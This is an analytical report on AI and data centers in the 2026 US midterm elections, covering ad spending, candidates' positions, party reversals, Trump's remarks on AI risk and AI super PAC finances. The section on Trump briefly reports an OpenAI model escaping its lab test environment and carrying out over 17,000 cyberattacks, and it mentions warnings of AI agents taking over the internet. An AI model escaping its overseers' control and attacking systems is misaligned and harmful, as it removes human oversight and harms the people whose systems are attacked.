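Neither AI nor data centers is on any of the four lists. If Wesleyan's coders had a category for them, each appeared in less than about 9 to 12 percent of airings. The coders may have counted an ad that blamed data centers for high electricity bills under energy policy or the cost of living. The tables also end three months before the election, before most of the data center money arrived.

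AdImpact's labels put data centers lower still, at 43rd of 78 issues for the cycle as of late August, between foreign policy and fundraising. Trump was the most common subject, appearing in more than 1.1 million broadcast airings by the end of June, according to an earlier AdImpact post. That is over 70 times the number of data center airings by late August.

The order of issues in campaign ads changed in the fall, but data centers did not reach the top. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) reported that the cost of living and taxes were the most mentioned issues in congressional ads by October 1. A Washington Post analysis a week later, quoted in Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising* (2026), concluded that ads were "all about the economy." After the election, AdImpact reported that housing and Immigration and Customs Enforcement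 had faded from Democratic ads and that data centers and corruption had taken their place. Trump was in 18 percent of Democratic broadcast airings in the general election, enough to keep him among the party's top three issues.

Corruption is a useful comparison because it is the other issue that grew in the fall, and Wesleyan measured it. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026* (2026) reports that government ethics came up in 30 percent of Democratic airings in Senate races and 28 percent in House races between September 7 and October 11. Across both parties, the share of House airings that mentioned ethics rose from 4.1 percent in 2024 to 23.6 percent in 2026. The 2026 House figure may change because software classified the ads from their audio alone, but the rise is too large for a revision to erase.

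Data center ads made up about 7 percent of Democratic spending, a much smaller part of the campaign than ethics ads. The comparison is rough because it sets a share of money against a share of airings, but the cost of an airing would have to differ several times over to close the gap. Democrats often used a data center's tax break as an example of favors for donors, and the Georgia ads against Jones did the same among Republicans. Such ads count under both ethics and data centers.

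Nationally, abortion is a closer comparison. By August it was in under 5 percent of the airings of every group except House Democrats, and Wesleyan described discussion of it as relatively rare. A subject with 3 or 4 percent of fall advertising is about as prominent. But abortion was falling from a high level after being a major theme in two elections, while data centers were rising from almost nothing.

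### Where the ads ran

Over half of the general election money, about $95 million, went into Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, according to Otterbein and Thompson. All four are Rust Belt states, where older industries have declined, and all had competitive races. Texas came fifth, with over $11 million. Georgia accounted for about 30 percent of the money in NPR's count through August but isn't among the top five for the general election.

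The spread of these ads suggests that campaigns bought them in states with both planned data centers and a close race. The number of data centers alone doesn't explain it, since Virginia has the second most planned but isn't at the top of the ad list. Texas has the most planned and Pennsylvania is third with 273, according to figures that Axios took from Cleanview, a market intelligence company. Pennsylvania has only 16 in operation, while Ohio has 80 operating and 140 planned.

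The Senate races in Ohio and Texas were about equally expensive, at roughly $300 million each between September 8 and October 25, according to Wesleyan's tables. But Democrats alone spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, while both parties together spent just over $11 million in Texas. The candidates explain some of the difference. Jon Husted, the Republican senator Brown was trying to unseat, had championed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor, so Brown's side could tie him to the issue personally. Its ads called Husted "the face of data centers" and blamed him for $2.5 billion in tax breaks.

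Data center ads made up less than 24 percent of Democratic spending on the Ohio Senate race from September 8 to late October. According to Wesleyan's figures, the Democratic side spent 36 percent of $90 million from September 8 to 27, 38 percent of $100 million in the next two weeks, and 41 percent of $111 million in the two weeks after that, or about $117 million in total. The Democrats' $28 million for data center ads equals 24 percent of that total, but it also covers Ohio's other races and ads from before September 8. Even a 12 percent share would be about three times the national average. Brown's campaign had three separate broadcast ads on the subject by late August. Republicans spent nothing on data center ads in the state.

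In a little-noticed race for the state legislature in the Philadelphia suburbs, the two parties spent over $4 million on data center ads, in about equal amounts, which rivaled the totals in some of the country's top races for governor and Senate. Residents of Montgomery County, in the same region, had rebelled against a planned cluster of data centers. Two Pennsylvania state Senate candidates, Tom Jones and Tracy Pennycuick, were already among the six advertisers that AdImpact identified in August as devoting the largest share of their messaging to data centers.

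Data centers suit state and local races as an issue because the winners have some say over what gets built. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told NPR that the federal government has little role in permitting new data centers. Through August, races for governor accounted for about $32 million of the $45 million, House races for $8 million and Senate races for $5.3 million. Ohio's expensive Senate contest changed that pattern in the fall, although Axios gives no breakdown by office for the general election.

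### Almost nobody advertised in favor

AdImpact couldn't identify any commercials that made an overtly positive case for data centers when Axios asked. But in August the firm had described one, a spot by the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas that linked the state's data center growth to Governor Greg Abbott. AdImpact's answer to Axios may cover only the general election, or the firm may have overlooked the spot.

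The industry did advertise, but mostly outside the election. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include leaders from Microsoft, Google and Meta, set up groups such as Oregon Connects and Connected Ohio to run ads in seven states. The Oregon ad closed with the line "Oregon's data centers: committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't," according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026). In late August, Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a multimillion-dollar campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group had about $50 million in cash. Ads like these don't have to support or oppose a candidate, which may be why they are missing from a count of what campaigns and outside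 groups spent on the general election.

Some advertisers did pay to defend data centers, but very few candidates defended them in their own ads. Absecon counted 10 who did among 685 campaigns. Candidates in favor of data centers usually left them out of their advertising. Husted, who had since introduced a bill to protect households from higher electricity rates, ran no ads on the subject.

In these counts, "negative" can describe either an ad's position on data centers or its tone. An ad in which a candidate promises to stop data centers from raising bills is negative about data centers but positive in tone, because it promotes the candidate who paid for it. AdImpact records tone separately. In August it reported that attacks on Husted cost about $2 million and made up 72 percent of all data center messaging with a negative tone, which implies that negative-tone ads accounted for about $2.8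 million of the $7.6 million. Most of the summer's broadcast money therefore paid for something other than pure attack ads, even though nearly all of the ads opposed data centers or supported limiting them.

### Did the ads mention AI itself?

Most published counts rely on AdImpact's label for data centers or on the phrase "data centers." No comparable total exists for ads that named AI as an issue. The wording of the data center ads suggests that many didn't mention AI. Of the five broadcast ads that AdImpact and NPR together quote at some length, only one uses the term. It supported David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor of Wisconsin, and promised that he would "stop AI data centers from making your energy bills skyrocket."

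The other four were about money, land and water. Marcy Kaptur, a Democratic representative from Ohio, accused an opponent of approving $2 billion for data centers and said their "massive usage is driving rates up even more." Tom Tiffany, Crowley's Republican opponent, called him "Data center David Crowley" and warned of dry lakes and paved-over family farms. The ad for Donalds and the one against Husted were about utility bills. Reporters and a data firm picked these five as examples, so the ads can't give a reliable percentage, but they show that a campaign could make its whole argument about data centers without the word "AI."

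Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told NPR that data centers let both parties talk about affordability. He said Democrats can also raise the environment, while Republicans can present themselves as opposing big corporations and "a system that doesn't care about you." None of these arguments depends on AI itself, and they would apply nearly as well to a warehouse that used as much electricity and got the same tax break.

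Some ads did discuss AI directly. *The AI Election*, a report by the Tech Oversight Project, found candidates who warned of the dangers of AI, connected it with insurers' denials of health coverage, or promised to protect children. In North Carolina's first congressional district, an ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having the support of an AI super PAC. The report probably undercounts ads that were only about AI, because its listed search terms don't include "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and staff would have found such ads mainly by accident or through the ad libraries. Ads from the super PACs that AI companies and investors fund don't make up for the undercount, since many of them avoided the subject.

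Data centers probably accounted for most of the advertising related to AI, while ads about chatbots, jobs or the risks of AI probably made up a small share. The size of that share is unknown, but if it had been large, AdImpact would have had a reason to report on it, as it did for data centers when they ranked only 43rd on its list.

### Ads made with AI

By September 4, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) had identified at least 164 ads generated or enhanced with AI, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million. In May it had found 33 such ads and about $20 million in spending. NPR's total for ads that mentioned data centers, through August, was a little over half the September figure.

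Wesleyan's researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers that an ad used AI, and watching for AI-generated images in the ads they were already coding. This catches obvious cases, such as a video of an opponent saying something they never said, but misses an ad whose background music or script came from a chatbot. Federal law doesn't require a disclaimer, and ads without one accounted for 78 percent of the spending. The true number of ads using AI is therefore higher, perhaps by a lot. The spending figure also includes the full cost of airing each ad, even when AI produced only a few seconds of video.

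Republican candidates and groups accounted for 83 percent of spending on ads made with AI (about $66 million), and Democratic sponsors for 14 percent (about $11 million). But Democrats outspent Republicans five to one on data center ads in the general election.

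## What did candidates and party leaders say about AI?

Outside their paid ads, candidates and party leaders who talked about AI in 2026 mostly talked about data centers. Several governors who had courted the industry in 2025 were restricting it by August 2026, and a growing number of Republican candidates joined Democrats in attacking it. President Trump kept promoting data centers and in September dismissed fears about AI itself as a hoax.

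### How many candidates raised AI

Parties normally write national platforms only for presidential elections, so campaign websites are the nearest thing to a written record of candidates' positions in 2026. The Washington Post analyzed the websites that summer. At least one candidate listed AI or data centers as an issue in 40 percent of races, according to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About*, and candidates in at least 45 states did so, according to Desjardins and Anderson's August 26 report for the PBS NewsHour.

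The 40 percent figure is a share of races, and the share of candidates is probably smaller. If every race had two candidates, the share who raised AI would be between 20 percent, if only one did in each of those races, and 40 percent, if both did. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy checked 30 campaign websites and found a clear position on AI on four of them, or 13 percent. A clear position is a stricter test than a mention, and the Center checked only presidential and Senate candidates, so the two figures can't show how fast the subject grew.

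In Gizmodo's comparison of candidates' websites, AI and data centers appeared on more sites than cryptocurrency, Israel, manufacturing, or race and racism, and on slightly fewer than guns. The topic was much less prominent in television ads, where AdImpact ranked data centers 43rd of 78 issues in late August. Candidates can add AI to a website without dropping another issue, such as health care. Gizmodo's comparison also leaves out the economy, health care and immigration, the issues most likely to be far ahead of AI.

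### Which themes were common

Data centers made up by far the largest share of the AI policies on the websites, according to Desjardins and Anderson. The Post also broke the subject into themes and compared the parties on each:

| Theme on candidates' websites | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| General harms of AI | 90% | 10% |
| Data centers | 84% | 16% |
| Police and military use of AI | 77% | 23% |
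| Children's safety | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| General benefits of AI | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

These percentages almost certainly show how the candidates who raised each theme split between the parties, because each row adds up to 100. Gizmodo instead describes them as showing how often each party's candidates spoke about a theme. About five in six of the candidates who wrote about data centers were Democrats, which doesn't mean that five in six Democrats wrote about them.

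Even among the candidates who mentioned AI's benefits, 70 percent were Democrats. Clara Ence Morse, one of the Post's reporters, told the NewsHour that the likely reason was that Democrats were more willing to bring up AI at all. If about three-quarters of all the discussion of AI on candidates' websites came from Democrats, then jobs, children's safety and police use were about equally important to both parties. China was the only clearly Republican theme.

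**Electricity bills and land.** Ence Morse thought voters' biggest concern about data centers was the environment, including water, pollution and land use, followed by energy prices. On a trip to Michigan, Vice President JD Vance instead guessed that "99% of the backlash" came from places where a data center meant higher utility costs, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution*.

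If people object only to their electricity bills, politicians can ask companies to pay for their own power. Trump's "ratepayer protection pledge" does this, and Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon have all signed it. But the pledge doesn't help a farmer who objects to having a data center next door.

Politicians in both parties attacked tech companies. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that letting "transhumanists in Silicon Valley" do what they want was neither acceptable nor "a politically viable approach," according to The Daily Signal's *Are Republicans Souring on Data Centers?* Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman from Michigan, also attacked "big tech billionaires." His Democratic challenger, William Lawrence, said the issue was uniting three-time Trump voters, environmentalists and people who didn't usually vote, because "none of us trust Big Tech."

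**Jobs.** Politicians used jobs to argue both for and against AI. Trump said that a mayor or governor should want a data center because "the jobs are enormous," while Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, told Wilson (2026) that he saw a political benefit in attracting data centers to one of the country's poorest states. Data centers create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim, according to Desjardins and Anderson. The argument against AI is that it will replace workers. Trump partly agreed in May, saying AI would probably kill jobs but also "create a lot of jobs," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026).

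Republicans who wrote about AI tended to present it as a race with China that the United States had to win. Party leaders also used this as their main argument against slowing construction. The argument is harder to use in a county where the question is whether to build on a particular field, and Republican candidates there often dropped it or put it second.

**Children's safety.** About three Democrats took up this theme for every Republican. It seems to have been a secondary subject in the campaigns that emphasized AI most. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article published on Election Day, lists races to watch for signs of AI's influence. The candidates' positions it describes concern jobs, data centers, transparency and superintelligence, and none concern children.

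**Catastrophic risk.** Few candidates campaigned on the danger of people losing control of AI. The clearest example is Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, who wanted a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called AI the most important issue of the election but tied it to jobs and affordability, according to Curi. Other safety-minded candidates Curi named included Scott Wiener in California, who had written a bill requiring transparency from AI developers, and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who had sponsored the first comprehensive state AI law. In the summer and fall, the loudest warnings about catastrophe came from the heads of AI companies.

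### Who changed position

Reversing a position is riskier for a politician than adding a paragraph to a website, because opponents can replay the old statement and the industry may stop donating. The reversals of 2026 are therefore better evidence than website text that politicians thought they could lose votes over data centers.

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, said in June 2025 that he was "proud" of Amazon's $20 billion data center investment, which he called the largest private investment in the state's history. His Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, later accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. On August 18, 2026, Shapiro signed an executive order aimed at "predatory developers," with what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation," according to *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted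 in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He then ran an ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers."

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, changed his position in a similar way. In 2025 he boasted that a $40 billion investment by Google made Texas "the epicenter of AI development." In June 2026 he wrote to the legislature asking it to make technology companies supply their own energy, infrastructure and water. In August he ordered the state's utility commission to audit every data center seeking a permit before the project could go ahead. He also wanted to end some tax incentives.

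Accounts differ on how far Abbott's August order went. Desjardins and Anderson called it a pause on data center construction, the second by any state, while Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) described a pause on projects seeking access to the power grid. Newsweek's narrower description fits an audit of permit applications better, since projects already under way could presumably continue. Abbott blamed the companies, which he said had refused to work with the state and "dug their own graves." His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the change an "election time political ploy."

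Other Republicans moved during the same weeks:

- Tom Tiffany, the nominee for governor of Wisconsin, had called data centers "exciting new technology" a few months earlier. By August he wanted to repeal their tax incentives. His campaign found a 2025 clip of his opponent, David Crowley, supporting an "AI and data hub" in the state, according to Semafor's *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers*.
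- Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's opponent in Michigan, came out for a one-year statewide moratorium, a temporary halt to construction.
- Barrett campaigned with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who called a broad moratorium "kind of a dangerous prospect," and the next day began airing an ad that boasted of a vote against his own party on data center subsidies.
- Chuck Gray won the primary for Wyoming's open House seat on August 18 after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*.

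Some Democrats opposed data centers more strongly than they had before, or more strongly than their party did. Keith (2026), in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, reported for NPR that El-Sayed held a rally in front of a data center site in Saline Township, Michigan, two months after OpenAI and Oracle had broken ground there. Days before he won the August primary, he called for state and federal moratoriums. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed the first statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers in July. Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker, who had praised data centers, also changed his position, according to Ence Morse.

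Byron Donalds, the Republican nominee for governor of Florida, did not reverse his position. He brought up the subject unprompted at an August event in Naples, telling the crowd he had "seen the polling" but that leadership meant more than following it. He agreed with Trump about AI but with voters about data centers, saying he didn't want one near anyone's home, including his own.

The Washington Post also tried to measure the shift over time. Jeremy Merrill, one of its reporters, analyzed politicians' newsletters and social media posts from 2024 to 2026 and estimated whether their messages about data centers were positive or negative. Three summaries of his results disagree on important points:

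- FlowingData, a website about charts and statistics, reports that Democrats had been negative since 2025 and became more so, while Republicans turned negative at the start of 2026.
- Ence Morse, Merrill's colleague, told the NewsHour in late August that Republicans had turned negative "just in the last few weeks."
- Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) agrees that both parties became more negative, but describes Republicans as the more negative of the two.

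The Brookings description is probably a mistake. In the other two accounts Democrats turned first, and the website count also found that Democrats were more critical of AI. It is less clear when Republicans turned. E&E News' *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* reported that in December 2025 most Republicans in Congress still said the country couldn't slow data center construction, and that Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene were among the few who raised alarms. Tiffany, Rogers and Barrett all reversed their positions in the spring or summer, which fits Ence Morse's date better. Both dates could be right if Republican messages turned negative early in the year, recovered and fell again.

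Merrill measured the tone of the posts, which reflects opinion rather than salience. A party can be entirely negative about data centers in only a handful of posts. Monthly counts of how often members of Congress mentioned AI compared with immigration or prices would better measure its importance to them, but nobody has published any.

### A warning from the Republican Senate committee

On August 19, reporters learned of a one-page memo to AI companies from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns. The committee warned that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown was attacking Senator Jon Husted for recruiting them. It argued that if Husted lost, politicians elsewhere would refuse to support the next project.

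In the memo, a party committee admitted that one of its own senators was in trouble over an issue the president championed. The committee wanted the industry to pay for an advertising campaign, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Republican strategists still seem to have taken the warning seriously. A week later, party officials were urging candidates to adapt their positions to local worries about electricity and water, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026).

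### What Trump said

Trump kept supporting data centers while others backed away from them. On August 19 he conceded that they "could use a little public relations help," but said that if he were a governor or mayor he would want one. His statements on the risks of AI itself changed direction several times.

In May, Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI because he worried that it could weaken America's advantage (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). He issued an order in June. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from the lab environment where the company was testing it and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. When a reporter asked about it, Trump said, "We're looking at controls," but he didn't want restrictions that would put the country second to China (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*).

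The sharpest turn came on September 14, when Trump dismissed warnings about AI in a series of posts. The weekend before, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling for slower development. He worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. In response, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

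Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump put the warnings about AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic. That accusation was odd, because the calls for oversight that provoked him had come from company executives, including Elon Musk, whose money was helping Republican candidates. Voters can't settle a dispute between the president and the heads of AI companies in a House race, since none of them was on the ballot.

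Three weeks later, Trump's tone had softened. On October 4, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as the companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

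In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

These statements are more consistent than they look. From May to November Trump kept raising the fear of losing ground to China, and he was open to controls only if they didn't slow American companies. But he went from treating people who worried about AI as enemies to treating them as a constituency to reassure. The October task force suggests that he, or his advisers, had come to see some political risk in treating them as enemies, although the cyberattacks and the executives' lobbying could also explain the task force.

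### Did the parties take opposite sides?

Republicans and Democrats made largely the same case about data centers in their ads, according to an NPR analysis republished by MPR News, and their candidates' proposals also overlapped. Most of the calls for a complete halt came from Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium early in 2026, according to Semafor, though Democrats at first declined to back Sanders's idea, according to *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026). But two Republicans, Rogers and Gray, also wanted to pause or stop construction, while two Democrats, Shapiro and Crowley, preferred allowing it with conditions.

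Each party was also divided. In Virginia, where Democrats control the whole state government, Governor Abigail Spanberger argued with a fellow Democrat, Senate President Pro Tem Louise Lucas, over tax breaks for new data centers. Among Republicans, Trump wanted communities to welcome data centers, Vance sympathized with people whose bills rose, and DeSantis signed a law in May protecting local control. Ence Morse noted that you can't guess a politician's position on AI from how liberal or conservative they are, the way you usually can on abortion or immigration.

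Regulation of AI itself came closer to a normal party dispute, because Trump opposed strict rules and blamed Democrats for demanding them. But Democrats had not agreed on an alternative. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries set up a commission to develop AI policy, and critics complained that its members were too close to the industry, according to Urwin. Republicans DeSantis and Hawley were also more hostile to the companies than many Democrats.

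In the standard model of issue voting, AI can move a vote only if the candidates differ on it. Suppose a voter gives data centers a weight of 0.6 and prices a weight of 0.4, and both candidates are 2 points from the voter's position on data centers. Data centers then add 1.2 to each candidate's total weighted distance from the voter, so the voter decides on prices despite caring more about data centers.

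Wisconsin's race for governor was close to that situation. Neither Tiffany nor Crowley wanted a moratorium, and both wanted some limits, so each campaign attacked the other's past enthusiasm. Such attacks can still work because voters respond to the position they believe a candidate holds. A voter who trusts Abbott's conversion sees a smaller gap between him and Hinojosa than one who thinks he will drop his new position after the election.

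The Republican Senate committee tried to create a clearer difference. According to Fortune (2026), its memo suggested that voters might prefer a Republican who would allow data centers only after a local vote, and only if they paid for their own power and water, over a Democrat who wanted to ban them. Republicans could draw that contrast in Florida, where the Democratic nominee, David Jolly, favored a moratorium and Donalds opposed one. It did not apply to Democrats like Crowley, who already took the middle position, and Rogers lost much of it in Michigan when he endorsed a moratorium himself.

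Voters in some primaries had a clearer choice. In Wisconsin, Crowley narrowly beat Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who wanted a moratorium, and in Michigan, Lawrence won a House nomination on an anti-data center message. By late August, the subject had reached the early maneuvering for the next presidential race. Otterbein and Thompson reported that Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia, a possible Democratic candidate, planned to visit the proposed site of an AI data center.

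## How much did AI groups spend on the 2026 elections?

The two main networks of AI super PACs spent about $63 million supporting and opposing congressional candidates in the 2026 cycle, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which tallies FEC filings through November 11. That was less than 2 percent of all outside spending on House and Senate races. Headlines often gave totals above $100 million because they counted money that donors had given or promised, much of which was never spent on a race.

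### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 under Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. It opposes policies that it thinks would "stifle innovation" or let China take the lead in AI, according to *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report republished by WYSU. Two affiliated super PACs buy its election ads, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones, so the network can help friendly candidates in either party. It copies the design of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and shares a strategist with it, according to *Networks*, part of the technology writer Molly White's spending tracker at Citation Needed.

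The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. It runs ads that promote the industry's agenda in Congress, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Four people and one firm gave about $75 million of the first $75.3 million raised by the super PAC Leading the Future. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, as NOTUS (2026) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, as did Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first three months of 2026, which was all the super PAC raised in that period, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

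### Public First and Anthropic's condition

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a co-founder and former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans. A third super PAC, Public First PAC, mostly passes money to those two. All three are tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and companies to tell the authorities what their most advanced systems are doing, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

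Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 but barred it from using the gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed in April. Reuters had wrongly reported at the time of the gift that the money would back candidates who supported regulation. In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million, and Anthropic (2026) announced that neither gift could be used to elect or defeat a candidate at any level. The money was for public education and policy work, and the company described it as a way to "raise the salience" of the debate.

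Public First's super PACs therefore needed other donors. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined filings for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and found that the nonprofit gave the super PACs $24.3 million: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. Public First PAC raised another $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The condition on the company's gifts doesn't cover its staff's personal donations.

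Those sums add up to about $27.7 million, close to the $26.8 million that the network spent on races. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, nearly 90 percent of the money came from donors whose names aren't public. By the end of June, the nonprofit had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

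The condition also has less effect than it appears to, because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. Still, Anthropic's $40 million does not belong in a total of election spending.

### Meta and the state races

Meta put $65 million into its own committees. According to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), it took back $25 million in October, leaving at most $40 million for the elections. The committees focus on state politics, especially in Texas and California, and Google has also funded one that works on California legislative races. In Texas, a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries, including the race for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

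State races matter to these companies because states have passed most of the AI laws they object to. Early in 2026, Leading the Future sent $3 million to the state committee American Mission Florida, and it has funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for Florida governor. It isn't clear whether any of that money paid for the pro-Donalds ad that attacked data centers. FEC data covers only federal races, so totals based on it leave out most of Meta's spending and these contributions from Leading the Future.

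Some smaller groups work at the federal level. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, started a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million on one House candidate who favored AI regulation. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, which is funded by tech workers and supports strict AI safety rules. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June.

Companies also have ordinary PACs, which give limited amounts directly to candidates. The PACs of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic gave campaigns a total of $2.4 million, including $62,000 from Anthropic's. People in the industry also donate personally. According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, AI companies and executives gave about $109,000 to House Speaker Mike Johnson and $104,000 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Gifts of that size to the leaders of both parties are a routine way to stay on good terms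 with whoever wins.

### Money raised, held and spent

A single dollar can appear in several totals. When Brockman gives it to Leading the Future, it counts as money raised. When Leading the Future sends it to Think Big, it counts as money paid out by one committee and raised by the other. The dollar reaches voters only when Think Big buys an ad for a candidate, which it reports as an independent expenditure. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that these figures can't be added together for this reason. Leading the Future's network reported $36.0 million in spending on candidates and $47.0 million in transfers to other committees. Adding the two would give $83.0 million and count at least $40 million twice, because Think Big and American Mission each received $20 million from Leading the Future.

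These are the totals that have caused most of the confusion:

| Total | What it counts | As of |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Raised by Leading the Future's whole network, by its own account | End of 2025 |
| $50.3 million | Raised by the Leading the Future super PAC, as reported to the FEC | End of 2025 |
| Over $140 million | Raised by Leading the Future's whole network, by its own account | April 2026 |
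| $75.8 million | Raised by its three super PACs | July 2026 |
| $43.3 million | Spent on congressional races by AI-focused super PACs | Mid-July 2026 |
| $55.5 million | Spent on federal races by AI-focused PACs | Mid-August 2026 |
| $50.7 million | Spent by the two main networks on primaries | Whole primary season |
| $8.5 million | Spent by the two main networks on the general election | October 26, 2026 |
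| $62.8 million | Spent by the two main networks on all federal races | November 11, 2026 |

The totals that Leading the Future announced, $125 million and $140 million, are higher than the FEC's figures partly because they include its nonprofit, Build American AI. The $125 million probably also included pledges. The network had $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, so if it had received the full $125 million, it would have spent $55 million in five months, when it had entered only two congressional races. The $50 million that Build American AI held in late August would account for most of the gap between the $140 million and what the super PACs had reported, but that money doesn't appear in public filings.

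Koltai cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million, but the super PACs can't have raised that much. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by then, and its whole network had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Even if all the remaining money was in the parent committee's account, the network had raised at most about $87 million.

The spending totals are more consistent than they seem. The $43.3 million that NPR reported is a count by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. It includes $23.5 million from Leading the Future and $16.6 million from Public First. The remaining $3.2 million is almost exactly what Larsen's super PAC had spent. The $55.5 million comes from White's tracker, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). That count came a month later and also covers more than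 the two big networks. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, found the $50.7 million in primary spending, which covers only the two big networks.

General election spending of $7.4 million by Leading the Future and $1.1 million by Public First brings the total to $59.2 million, $3.6 million less than the November figure. More than half of the difference comes from one House primary in New York, where Sledge counted $21.3 million and PaidForPolitics counts $23.2 million.

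The networks don't seem to have spent heavily in the last week, though Sledge thought they might. PaidForPolitics counts $6.8 million from Leading the Future's side and $1.1 million from Public First's in general election races with a declared winner. The $7.9 million total is slightly below what The Intercept had counted before the vote, perhaps because a few races were still undecided.

Public First's super PACs spent nearly everything they had, while Leading the Future's spent less than half of what they had raised and entered the final week with about $34 million. Unspent money can still influence politicians, since a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill has to consider where it might be spent. White told NPR that a main purpose of these super PACs was to send a message to other candidates.

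### Compared with other spenders

Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on the 474 House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The two AI networks' share was:

62.8 ÷ 3,690 = 1.7 percent

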